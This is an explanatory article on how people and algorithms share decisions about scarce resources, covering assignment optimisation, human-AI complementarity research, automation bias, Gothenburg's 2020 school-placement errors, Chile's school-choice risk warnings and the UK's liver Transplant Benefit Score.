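# How people and algorithms share the matching of people to scarce resources, and the harms of automating too much of it

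## How people and algorithms share allocation decisions

An allocation system is the set of rules, software and staff that decides who receives a limited resource, such as a school place, a donated organ, a subsidised flat or a job interview. Most of these systems do some form of matching, which means pairing people with the available resources. Clerks, doctors and caseworkers once did this with paper files and waiting lists. Public agencies, hospitals and employers now give part of the work to algorithms, from simple points formulas to machine-learning models that estimate an applicant's prospects from past cases. Staff still write the rules and enter the data, and in many systems they have some discretion to override the algorithm's recommendations.

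A liver can go to the wrong patient because a hospital follows an algorithm's faulty score or because a surgeon ignores a sound one. Since there are never enough livers, another patient then misses out on a transplant and may never find out.

### Three designs

The simplest design is a priority score, a number that sets each applicant's place in the queue. The score may come from a points table, with points for years of waiting and severity of illness, for example, or from a model that predicts something like the chance of dying without treatment. When a place opens, staff offer it to the person at the top of the list or to the first person who fits. Agencies can seldom observe need directly, so their models often predict a proxy outcome, a measurable event used in place of need. If that event is a hospital visit, people who are ill but don't go to hospitals rank lower.

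Other systems match a whole batch of people at once. A model first estimates how well each person would do in each available place, and an optimiser then searches for the set of pairings whose estimates add up to the highest total. This approach is used in refugee resettlement, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) applies it to hospital appointments, leaving some patients for a person to place.

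School admissions usually combine families' rankings of schools with each school's ranking of children, which is based on official criteria such as siblings or distance. In the version that economists call deferred acceptance, every child first applies to the top school on the family's list. Each school provisionally keeps the highest-priority applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who apply to the next school on their lists. A child with a provisional place can still lose it to a later applicant with higher priority. The rounds continue until no new applications remain. This requires no prediction, but families need to know something about the schools and their own chances, and the software processes an ill-informed list the same way as a well-informed one.

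How staff can influence an allocation depends on the system's design. In a queue, a caseworker can skip a name. With an optimiser, reassigning one person usually means reassigning someone else too. In a school assignment mechanism, officials have most of their influence when they write the priority rules, before any applications arrive.

### The assignment problem

The optimiser solves a standard mathematical problem called the assignment problem. Here b(i,j) is the predicted benefit of putting person i in place j, and x(i,j) is 1 if person i gets place j and 0 if not. The program chooses the x values that maximise the sum of b(i,j) · x(i,j) over all people and places, while giving nobody more than one place and keeping every place within its capacity. Twenty people and twenty single places allow more than two quintillion complete pairings, far too many to check one by one. The Hungarian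 algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing without trying them all.

Two people and two places are enough to show why the decisions hang together. The numbers are each person's chance of success.

| | Place 1 | Place 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.2 |

An official who starts with the best single match puts P in place 1, since 0.9 is the highest number in the table. Q then gets place 2, and the expected number of successes is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Putting P in place 2 and Q in place 1 raises it to 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Although P does better than Q in both places, being in place 1 rather than place 2 adds 0.5 to Q's chance of success and only 0.1 to P's.

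Suppose the model makes a single error and puts Q's chance in place 1 at 0.25. The better assignment then seems to be worth only 1.05, so the optimiser chooses the one worth 1.1 instead. The error about Q changes P's placement too, although every prediction about P was right. In a batch of several hundred people, one bad estimate can set off a chain of such changes.

Overrides affect other people in the same way. A caseworker who reads only P's file sees a 0.9 chance of success in place 1 and 0.8 in place 2, so they move P to place 1. This is sensible for P but lowers Q's chance by 0.5. To raise the total, the caseworker would have to know of something that brings P's true chance in place 2 below 0.4, such as P having no way of getting there in the mornings. Facts like this are often missing from the data.

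If all the places are alike, a queue in order of predicted benefit gives the highest total, because the only decision is who gets a place. But flats differ from one another, as do organs, so a queue for them can repeat the official's mistake. Many agencies also deliberately rank by need rather than benefit. The sum of 1.5 lets a gain to Q offset an equal loss to P, but an agency may reasonably prefer to help the worst-off applicant first, even if that lowers the total.

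### Complementarity and its sources

The caseworker who knows about P's mornings has private information, meaning facts about a case that one party has and the other lacks. The algorithm can have private information too, for instance from thousands of past cases that no caseworker has read. Private information is one of two sources of complementarity that Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) identify in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. Complementarity means that a person and an algorithm together do better, on average, than either does alone. The other source is differences in ability. Even with identical files, people and models process them differently and make different mistakes.

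Their worked example has 25 cases. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. The person is right in the other 8 cases the AI gets wrong, so someone who always knew which of them to trust would make only 5 errors. Getting those 5 right would require the two to work out an answer together that neither had alone. In the example, a real team makes 9 errors, which avoids 4 of the AI's 13.

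Hemmer and colleagues then tested each source in its own online experiment. In one, 101 participants estimated house prices, first alone and then after seeing a model's estimate. Some also saw a photograph of the house, which the model did not have. The model alone missed by $163,080 on average. Participants who used the model's estimate without the photograph missed by $160,095, which was not significantly better. Those who had both missed by $148,009, a significant improvement over the model. Participants with the photograph missed by $200,510 when working alone, so a weaker judge can still improve a stronger one's estimates by adding information the stronger one lacks.

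The experiment on ability used blurred images and 144 participants. The researchers trained one of two models to complement people by doing well on images they find hard, and picked 15 test images on which both models had the same error rate, 26.7%. Teams with the ordinary model erred 24.7% of the time, and teams with the complementary model 14.6%, a large difference given that the models made equally many errors. The choice of images favoured the complementary model, which was less accurate across the full test set, with an error rate of 33.8% against 26.7%.

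Correlated errors, mistakes that two decision makers tend to make on the same cases, reduce this benefit. If all 13 of the AI's mistakes in the 25 cases had fallen among the person's 15, each would be as accurate as before, but the person could not correct any of the AI's answers. In practice the overlap is partial. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared panels of three people with a language model on AI safety questions. The panels were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%. The correlation between their errors was 0.41, against 0.60 between two different models, so an agency that wants a check on its model would probably do better with a panel of people than with a second model. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of clinicians and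 AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because their errors differed and cancelled out.

A group can let errors cancel by pooling its answers. A single official with a score on the screen has to decide how far to believe it, often with little idea of how good it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when such a person can be sure of gaining from the AI. If the person knew exactly how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, a rule that is certain to improve on the person's own judgement exists only if

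γ < δ × (share of noise in the person's own estimate).

Here γ is the largest covariance the person considers possible between their own errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any AI that reaches some minimum accuracy meets the condition. If they are positively correlated, the AI has to be more accurate or the person less accurate. For an expert with little noise, the right-hand side is small, so the condition is very hard to meet. Byun and Wilder also compared human and language-model errors on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found them positively correlated. Prompts asking the model to look for what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

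People can also misuse an algorithm's advice by counting the same evidence twice. For example, a model may raise a housing applicant's score because of three recent hospital stays, and a caseworker who has read about those stays in the file may then treat the high score as a separate reason for alarm. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a theoretical decision maker with this habit. In its analysis, advice helps when the AI and the person draw on mostly different evidence. At intermediate overlap, a strong AI helps but a weak one makes the person's decisions worse. At high overlap, the assisted person is never the best choice, so either the person or the AI should decide alone. The boundaries between these cases depend on how badly people double-count, but caseworkers and models very often use the same file.

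### Over-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means following an algorithm's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better. *Show me the evidence* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include giving an AI system a decision that should not go to one at all. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the opposite failing, under-reliance, as rejecting correct advice. High accuracy alone does not show that people rely on a system well, because someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, without having judged anything.

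The idea of automation bias comes from older research on aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, borrows a definition from that research, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead to commission errors, where people act on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Omission errors are harder to catch in allocation. If a family with a low score gets no visit, for example, nobody collects the facts that would have shown the score was wrong.

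The same group of people can reject too much correct advice and accept too much wrong advice. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They also accepted most of the wrong advice. When the researchers added explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of data, participants followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). The added information made them more likely to accept the advice but no better at telling whether it was correct. In every condition, a participant who accepted all the advice would have been right more often than the average participant was.

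According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide the systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The objection seems right for allocation. A caseworker who has five minutes per file and must justify every departure from the score in writing may know all about automation bias and still follow the score.

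### The record of joint decisions

The broadest evidence on how well people and AI perform together comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

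Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was stronger, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to distrust the AI. They point to experiments that used the same interface and equally accurate AI advice for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds from photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

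The type of task also mattered. Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as most allocation staff do, showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks that involved creating open-ended content showed a gain of 0.19. The difference between the two was significant, but the gain was not clearly different from zero. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person took the AI's input and made the final decision. This is also the usual arrangement in public offices, and it has the worst record when the model predicts better than the staff. The obvious alternative is to give people and the model the parts of the work each does best, but only 3 experiments had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Agencies have reasons to keep people involved even if this somewhat lowers average accuracy.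 Vaccaro and colleagues mention settings where people can prevent rare and very damaging errors. An agency also may not know whether people or the model perform better until it has tested both, so it cannot simply choose the better one beforehand.

The experiments in the 2024 analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and mostly used non-generative AI, such as image classifiers and risk models. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to search for, read and code experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 the collection held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes because most studies never tested the AI alone. Results were better in experiments with some division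 of labour, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further experiments. The 2024 analysis is still more relevant to allocation, because most allocation scores come from the kind of predictive model it covers.

The participants may have had no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Among experiments that gave explanations, those with such feedback showed an average gain of 0.30 over the better party, and those without it showed a loss of 0.31. None of these studies varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them could explain the result. If the pattern is real, it is discouraging for allocation, because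 a housing officer learns months later, if ever, whether a placement worked out, and never learns how another applicant would have done in the same flat.

The 2024 analysis also did not separate out tasks in which cases compete for a fixed supply. Most experiments of this kind score each answer by itself. In the two-person example, that scoring would count the caseworker's override as an improvement, because P does better in place 1.

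### Excessive automation

An agency may automate for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The economist Daron Acemoglu's essay *Harms of AI* (2021) argues that firms can automate more than is good for society. A firm compares the cost of a machine with the wage it would save. If the wage is higher than the value of what the worker could produce elsewhere, part of the saving is only a transfer from the worker to the firm, and the firm will automate tasks that the machine hardly improves. Acemoglu calls the results "so-so technology". MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the example of call centres, where automation does not always raise productivity but costs firms less than workers do. In 2021, Acemoglu presented excessive automation as a danger to understand early, and acknowledged that there was not yet conclusive evidence of large harm.

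The same argument applies to allocation, except that here the applicants lose out. Suppose a housing agency would save £50,000 a year in staff time by no longer reviewing files by hand. The extra errors would cause losses equivalent to £200,000, of which £20,000 would fall on the agency through appeals and repeat applications and the rest on applicants. The agency would be £30,000 better off and would probably go ahead, even though the agency and applicants together would be £150,000 worse off. Automation is excessive in this sense when an algorithm is given more of a decision than is best once everyone's losses are counted. The risk is greatest where the adopter bears few of those losses. Applicants for public housing or a transplant usually have no other provider, so the agency does not lose them as a shop would lose customers. Job applicants can try other employers, but that may not help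 if those employers use the same or a very similar model, which is known as monoculture.

Staff time costs money, though, and an agency that spends less on reviewing files may be able to house more people. The same accounting can also support more automation. When the caseworker moves P to place 1, Q loses half a success, and that loss does not appear in P's file or in the agency's budget. If such overrides are common and caseworkers seldom have information that the model lacks, applicants would be better off if caseworkers had less discretion.

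## School places in Gothenburg and Chile

On 30 April 2020, the Swedish city of Gothenburg published school placements for thousands of children. In earlier years administrators had worked these out in spreadsheets. This time they used software, and the results startled many parents. About a hundred children from Majorna, a district near the centre, got places at schools across the river that divides the city. The two areas look close on a map, but the children would have had to travel by tram, bus and boat. Four children from the same block got places at four different schools.

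The fullest account is a chapter by Charlotta Kronblad in *Algorithmic rule* (2025), a book from the Brussels think tank FEPS. Kronblad, a former lawyer who studies digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg, has a stake in the story, since the software placed one of her sons and she sued the city. But she says the city's auditors later confirmed her main points, and the city has published its own figures.

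### The rule and the code

Under Sweden's Education Act, a municipality must give children the schools their parents choose, unless this would keep another child from getting a place near home. If a city ranks children by distance, the courts expect it to measure the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg had also promised every child a school within a set distance along such a route, about 2 km up to year 3, 4 km in years 4 to 6 and 8 km in years 7 to 9 (Göteborgs Stad, *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan*, 2020).

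The software measured distance in a straight line. According to Kronblad, the auditors also found that it had the wrong addresses for some schools and took too little account of parents' choices. It was rule-based software with no machine learning, and anyone who knew the city could have understood why measuring in a straight line was a mistake.

Suppose a school on the south bank has one place left. Child A lives on the north bank, 700 metres away in a straight line but 5 km on foot. Child B lives on the south bank and has a 1 km walk. B is entitled to the place under the legal measure, but the software gives it to A. B then takes the place C would have had at a second school, and C ends up at a third.

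The number of misplaced children depends on how "misplaced" is defined. The school authority admitted that it had broken its own 8 km limit and offered new places to the 450 children beyond it. *Tech seminar* (2022), the Stockholm School of Economics' announcement of a talk by Kronblad, puts the number at over 1,000 of 12,000, counting every child who would have gone to a different school if the code had followed the law. In an article for FEPS (2025), Kronblad writes that about 700 children had to spend all their junior high school years at the wrong school.

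The city's preliminary figures make a number around 1,000 plausible. In 2020, 13% of children got none of the schools they had asked for, up from 4% the year before. The city warned against comparing the two years because families could list five schools in 2020 instead of three, but longer lists should have lowered that percentage. About 10,700 families submitted choices, so if the percentages refer to them, the nine-point rise amounts to about 960 children.

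Kronblad's article also describes the software as using only distance. This may be an overstatement, since 78% of children got their first choice, although many families would have picked the nearest school anyway.

### Why nobody stopped it

Headteachers and the software's developers had warned the authority that the system was using straight-line distances, and the software company added that this would produce anomalous results. The authority went ahead anyway and made only a few spot checks before publishing. Its procedure required staff to refer to a supervisor any placement that went against the parents' wishes, but they didn't. The person who formally made the decisions had never seen them.

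Kronblad reports the auditors' explanation that the authority feared administrators would be tempted to change individual placements if they read them. The fear had some basis. According to Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020), outside reviewers found that parents, managers and politicians had all put improper pressure on individual caseworkers. In the cases they sampled, no child had wrongly gained a place that way. Still, when schools are full, a caseworker who finds a place for a persistent family leaves one fewer for quieter families.

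But staff can read a list of placements without being able to edit it. A count of the children beyond the 8 km limit would have shown that something was wrong, as would the jump from 4% to 13%. The authority could then have corrected the distance measure and run the software again before notifying any families. This was an extreme case of over-reliance, since apart from the spot checks nobody looked at the output until the parents did.

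### Why appeals could not repair it

By 20 May the city had received about 875 appeals and 2,500 requests to change schools. It apologised and began sending new offers, first to about 70 children entering year 4, including some whose parents had not appealed. It also promised that no child would lose a place they wanted to keep.

That promise was fair to families who had already made plans, but it ruled out correcting every wrong placement. In the example, a caseworker who opens child C's file may find that B has the disputed place at the second school and lives closer to it, so the decision looks correct. The error is A's placement, at a school that C may never have asked for. To give C the right place, the city would have to move B back to the first school and A out of it, and both families could refuse. Kronblad notes that a child's placement may depend on a faulty decision five steps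 away, which no parent could discover from a single decision letter.

The city therefore had to find spare places or create new ones. It expanded some schools, which the outside reviewers thought may have given individual pupils special treatment. Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten* records that the city also had to tell families that many schools were full and that it could not offer everyone a new place. The reviewers found that instructions had changed during the work, so staff had not treated all cases alike. Staff were also correcting the software's errors by hand without a case-management system, so they may have missed important information and changed decisions without good grounds.

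### The burden of proof

Kronblad sued the city in May 2020. She asked the Administrative Court in Gothenburg to review the legality of the code and of the whole process, rather than to change her son's placement, because a ruling against them would have made the city redo every placement, including those of children whose parents had not appealed. She argued that the software had made the decisions by itself, which Swedish law did not yet allow in municipalities, and that it had used the wrong distances and disregarded parents' choices. Her evidence was an analysis of the actual placements, from which she inferred how the code must work. She had asked the city for the code in about 20 emails but never got it.

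The city replied that it had done its best to follow parents' wishes and that the software was only a support tool, but it submitted no evidence for either claim. In case 6541-20, the court held that Kronblad had to disprove the city's claims and "prove that the placement decisions were made by computer software". She could not do that without the code, so she lost.

Kronblad's criticism of this judgment is convincing. The city could have settled the question of distances with a single file. The court had a duty to investigate and could have ordered the city to produce the code. It could also have shifted the burden of proof to the city, as Swedish courts sometimes do when only one side has access to the evidence.

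The appeal court refused to hear the case, and Kronblad turned to the Supreme Administrative Court. The auditors published their report in March 2021, while she was waiting. Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021) describes "serious failings" in the handling of school choice. The auditors gave the school board the more serious of their two grades of criticism for these failings, but still recommended discharging it from liability. Kronblad sent the report to the court as new evidence. The court refused leave to appeal without giving reasons, so no court ever examined the code.

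Since July 2022, Swedish law has allowed municipalities to automate such decisions, so the first of Kronblad's arguments would fail today. She cites a 2024 ruling in which a court required a municipality to account for the information behind a decision under appeal, which might help a parent in the same position. She also wants the law to put the burden of proof on the public body that runs the software and to let courts rule on the code itself.

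Gothenburg changed its rules and reorganised the work. In the next round of placements, 5% of children got none of their choices, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola*. That is close to the level before the software was introduced, although the round was smaller and a lower share of families had listed any schools. A city can also define distance in its rules so clearly that a programmer can't misread it. For sibling priority, the City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement* specifies that distance is measured along the pedestrian and cycle network, and explicitly excludes distance "as the crow flies".

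### What families need to know

A school assignment can also go wrong when the software works as intended, because families may submit poor lists. When places are assigned by deferred acceptance, economists tell parents to list the schools they like in order of preference. A child who tries for a popular school and fails loses nothing, because places at the second school on the list are still provisional. Economists call such a method strategy-proof, meaning that a family can never do better by misstating its preferences.

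The main alternative, the Boston mechanism, favours children who rank a school higher. Ranking a popular school first is therefore risky, because a child who is rejected may find their second choice already filled by children who ranked it first. Parents have to weigh how much they like a school against their child's chance of getting in.

New Haven, Connecticut, used the Boston mechanism until 2019. *Research lessons for practical school choice policy*, published by Microeconomic Insights, recounts how the economists Adam Kapor, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman surveyed families there. The families were trying to be strategic, but their estimates of their chances were off by 30 to 40 percentage points on average. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a research survey, cites an estimate that such errors reduced New Haven families' welfare by 24% compared with what they could have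 had if fully informed. Kapor and colleagues calculated that deferred acceptance would serve these families better. The Boston mechanism would have been better if their beliefs had been accurate, because it lets people show how strongly they want a particular school. The city switched to deferred acceptance after seeing the results.

With a strategy-proof algorithm, a family gains nothing by ranking schools out of its true order of preference, but it can still miss a good school it has never heard of. San Francisco had this kind of problem. In 2011 the school district adopted an algorithm that matched students to schools using ranked lists, partly to reduce segregation. By 2018 many schools were more segregated than their neighbourhoods, and the board of education voted to redesign the system.

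Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) looked into why in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*. They interviewed 13 parents, analysed discussions on Reddit and examined 4,594 kindergarten applications. The designers had assumed that families would have preferences over all the schools and report them truthfully. But learning about schools took a lot of time, some families could not manage a long commute, and many parents distrusted the process enough to try to game it, although the method was meant to make gaming pointless. Every interviewed household that gave its educational background included someone with a bachelor's degree, so families with less time and education probably struggled more than these interviews show.

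San Francisco's algorithm could satisfy the submitted lists very well and still produce segregated schools if families with different incomes and information listed different schools. A check like the one Gothenburg skipped might have found nothing wrong with San Francisco's code.

### The warnings in Chile and New Haven

Chile began introducing deferred acceptance nationwide in 2016, and about 450,000 applicants took part in 2020. Applicants can list as many schools as they like, but on average they list only 2.8 in their first submission. In *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2022) used a government survey to investigate why families list so few. The 48,929 applicants who completed it had already applied but did not yet know their results.

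Only 17% of applicants said they knew a randomly chosen nearby school well, while 64% said this of their first choice. The most common reason for not adding more schools, given by 35%, was that they expected to get into one already on their list. Many of them overestimated their chances. Applicants with some risk of getting no place at all put their chances of getting one at 76% on average, when the true average was 44%. Even those with almost no chance put it at nearly 70%.

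A simplified version of the reasoning shows why this matters. The benefit of adding one more school to the end of a list is

r × a × v

where r is the chance that every school already on the list turns the child down, a is the chance that the new school then accepts the child, and v is how much better that school is than having no place. With the average figures above, families think r is 24% when it is really 56%. An extra school then looks worth less than half of what it is, and a family may reasonably decide not to spend a Saturday visiting one.

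Families can't easily correct this themselves, because their chances depend on where everyone else applies, and only the platform has that information. Before the deadline, the organisation running the warnings took applications from the previous year or from the current round so far, drew lottery numbers and simulated the whole assignment 500 times to predict the risk of no placement for any list. From 2018 to 2020, a parent who clicked "submit" on a list with a risk above 30% saw a pop-up with the message that many families were applying to the same schools and that there were not enough places. The parent could add schools, as the pop-up suggested, or submit the list unchanged.

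The cutoff made the warning easy to evaluate, because families with a predicted risk of 29% are much like those at 31%, but only the second group got the warning. A sudden difference in behaviour at 30% is therefore very likely due to the warning. Arteaga and colleagues found that it caused 21.6% of applicants to add at least one school. Among these, the risk of going unplaced fell by 15.5 percentage points, or 58%. Averaged over everyone who got the warning, including the large majority who changed nothing, the fall was 3.3 points. The children whose families responded also enrolled in schools that raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations more, though these schools were more likely to charge a monthly fee.

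In New Haven, where the warnings came by email with a link to a simulator, 13.8% of applicants near the cutoff lengthened their lists, and their risk fell by 42%. The sample was much smaller than Chile's, but the similar result in a very different school system makes it less likely that the effect was limited to Chile.

The information about risk seems to have made the difference. In both places, messages that encouraged families to add schools but left out the risk had no effect. When the Chilean platform required some applicants to list more schools without explaining why, few of those who got places enrolled in them. A family can fill the extra lines with schools it doesn't want, and no algorithm can detect this from the list.

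The researchers had ties to the programme they studied. Neilson founded ConsiliumBots, the non-profit that ran the warnings, Kapor and Zimmerman advise it, and Felipe Arteaga had worked on the policy at Chile's education ministry. According to Microeconomic Insights, Neilson, Kapor and Zimmerman received no payment from ConsiliumBots in connection with the research. The main result is hard to attribute to a favourable choice of cases, because it draws on about 41,000 applicants near a cutoff that had no role before the policy.

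In Chile, families and the platform each had information the other lacked. Families knew, or could find out, whether a school would suit their child, and the platform could estimate the chance of getting in. Each did the part it was better at, and families still decided the final list. In Gothenburg, the headteachers and developers knew that distances were measured in straight lines, and any parent in Majorna could have told the authority about the river. The authority ignored the headteachers and developers, and did not hear from parents until the placements were out.

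Parents' local knowledge is much easier to use before the software runs than afterwards. When a Chilean parent adds a school before the deadline, the algorithm includes it when working out everyone's placement together. A Gothenburg parent could object only after the assignment was complete, when almost any change meant finding a spare place or taking one from another child.

Chile also had spare school places. The average applicant lived in an area where 42% of places were still empty after the first round, and most of the additional placements were at schools that weren't full. In a city where nearly every school is full, a warning could help one family find a place only if another family lost theirs. The children who gained might still be those who needed a place more, but the total number placed would hardly change.

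More precise information about admission chances can also do harm. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) argues that students who learn that their chances are poor may stop researching schools, even when further research would have helped them. The Chilean warning avoids some of this because it gives the risk for the whole list and suggests a way to reduce it. Displaying the odds for each school might well discourage families from applying to popular ones, even though under deferred acceptance an unlikely first choice doesn't reduce their chances at the other schools on their list.

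A good list of school preferences remains useful after the first assignment. In 2024, 117,409 Chilean applicants kept their original rankings active for the waiting-list stage, and 9,502 of them, about 8%, got a better place or got a place after having none, according to *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026). As places opened up, the system filled them using the rankings and priorities it already had, so families could move up without appealing or persuading a caseworker that their child was a special case.

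## Donor livers in the United Kingdom

When an organ donor dies, staff have only hours to choose who on the waiting list will receive the liver. Until March 2018, transplant centres in the United Kingdom made most of these choices themselves. Each of the seven centres had priority for livers from hospitals in its own zone and gave them to the patients it judged most in need. A patient's chances of receiving a liver therefore depended partly on which centre's list they were on and who else was on it.

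NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ allocation, then introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. For each liver, software now ranks most of the adults waiting anywhere in the country by their Transplant Benefit Score, an estimate of how much longer each would live with that liver than without a transplant. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, believe it is the first scheme to offer organs on the basis of a statistical prediction of benefit. Most countries have traditionally ranked patients by urgency, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

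The score reflects a choice between need, utility and benefit, three goals that the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains to people on the list. A need-based scheme puts the sickest people first, so fewer people die waiting, but recipients may not live as long after the transplant. A utility-based scheme favours those who will live longest after a transplant, which leaves the sickest at greater risk. The UK chose benefit, which combines the two by giving priority to people who would die soon without a transplant but live long with one.

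To compare these goals, Allen and colleagues built two survival models from national records, one for patients on the waiting list and one for patients after a transplant. They then simulated which patients in a separate group would have received each liver under the first model alone, the second alone and the two combined, and found that the combination did best. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the planners counted survival from the day a patient joined the list, so deaths on the waiting list would count against a scheme that gave livers only to patients likely to do well after surgery.

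### From donor to named patient

The score applies only to livers from donors after brain death, whose hearts are still beating when doctors confirm death. Some patients have priority over everyone with a score. They include people whose liver has suddenly failed, children with hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer, and people who also need a heart, lung or intestine. If surgeons can split the liver, a child may get the smaller part. Staff then offer the rest to patients on the ordinary adult list.

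NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the next steps. The software first chooses at random between two lists of patients. It chooses the list for chronic liver disease and hepatocellular carcinoma, a type of liver cancer, 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, it chooses the list for less common conditions, known as variant syndromes, and ranks those patients by waiting time. For the first list, the software leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg, applies rules on blood groups and calculates a score for each remaining patient.

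The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The patient facts include age, diagnosis, year of registration, kidney support, fluid in the abdomen, previous abdominal surgery and several blood results. For patients with liver cancer, the number and size of their tumours also count. The donor facts are age, cause of death, diabetes, type of donor, blood-group compatibility and whether the liver meets the criteria for splitting.

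Each of the two survival models starts from a standard curve, which gives the share of patients still alive after each day, and adjusts it for these facts. Adding up a patient's chances of being alive on each of the next 1,826 days gives the number of days they can expect to live in the next five years. The software does this once for each model and subtracts:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

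The patient with the largest difference comes first. The order could be different for another donor's liver, because the first number depends partly on the donor.

The patient's centre then has 45 minutes to reply and can accept the liver only for that named patient. If it declines, the offer passes to the next person in the ranking, who may be at another centre. NHS Blood and Transplant reminds centres in *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* that the ranking also depends on them sending in fresh test results. A patient who has got worse since the last update will rank too low.

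### The five-year window

Both predictions stop after five years, so the score leaves out any later benefit. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old are competing for one liver. This table uses invented numbers to show how many of those five years each patient can expect to live.

| | 30-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years, without a transplant | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Next 5 years, with a transplant | 4.7 | 4.3 |
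| **Gain over 5 years (the score)** | **1.2** | **2.8** |
| Next 20 years, without a transplant | 6 | 2 |
| Next 20 years, with a transplant | 16 | 10 |
| **Gain over 20 years** | **10** | **8** |

The 60-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain more over 20 years. The younger patient's score is limited because someone who can expect to live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant can gain at most 1.5 years in that time. Time on the list doesn't raise the score, so in practice the younger patient has to get sicker or wait for the people ahead to leave the list.

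Researchers found the same pattern when they modelled the score for people with chronic liver disease who had been assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, combining their records with some synthetic data. These are the median predictions, in days:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Expected survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
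| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The predictions with a transplant are almost the same for both groups and not far below the maximum of 1,826 days, so nearly all of the difference in scores comes from the predictions without a transplant. Even if a transplant guaranteed the typical younger patient all five years, their score would be 1,826 − 861 = 965, far below the typical older patient's. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer when their disease was still too mild to meet the usual threshold for joining the list, while many younger patients had to be severely ill to score that high.

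The two age groups were about equally ill on three standard measures of liver disease. The score could still be right about their need, because those measures leave out age and older people may die sooner with the same blood results. Before the scheme began, 13% of patients aged 60 and over died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with about 7% of patients aged 25 to 39.

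But the model may exaggerate the difference. It predicts survival without a transplant from the records of people who were waiting for one. If surgeons used to operate on young patients as soon as they got worse, few of them would have died on the list, and the model would wrongly predict that young patients can safely wait. The Edinburgh researchers also warned that biases in waiting-list data and limited follow-up could make the predictions less accurate.

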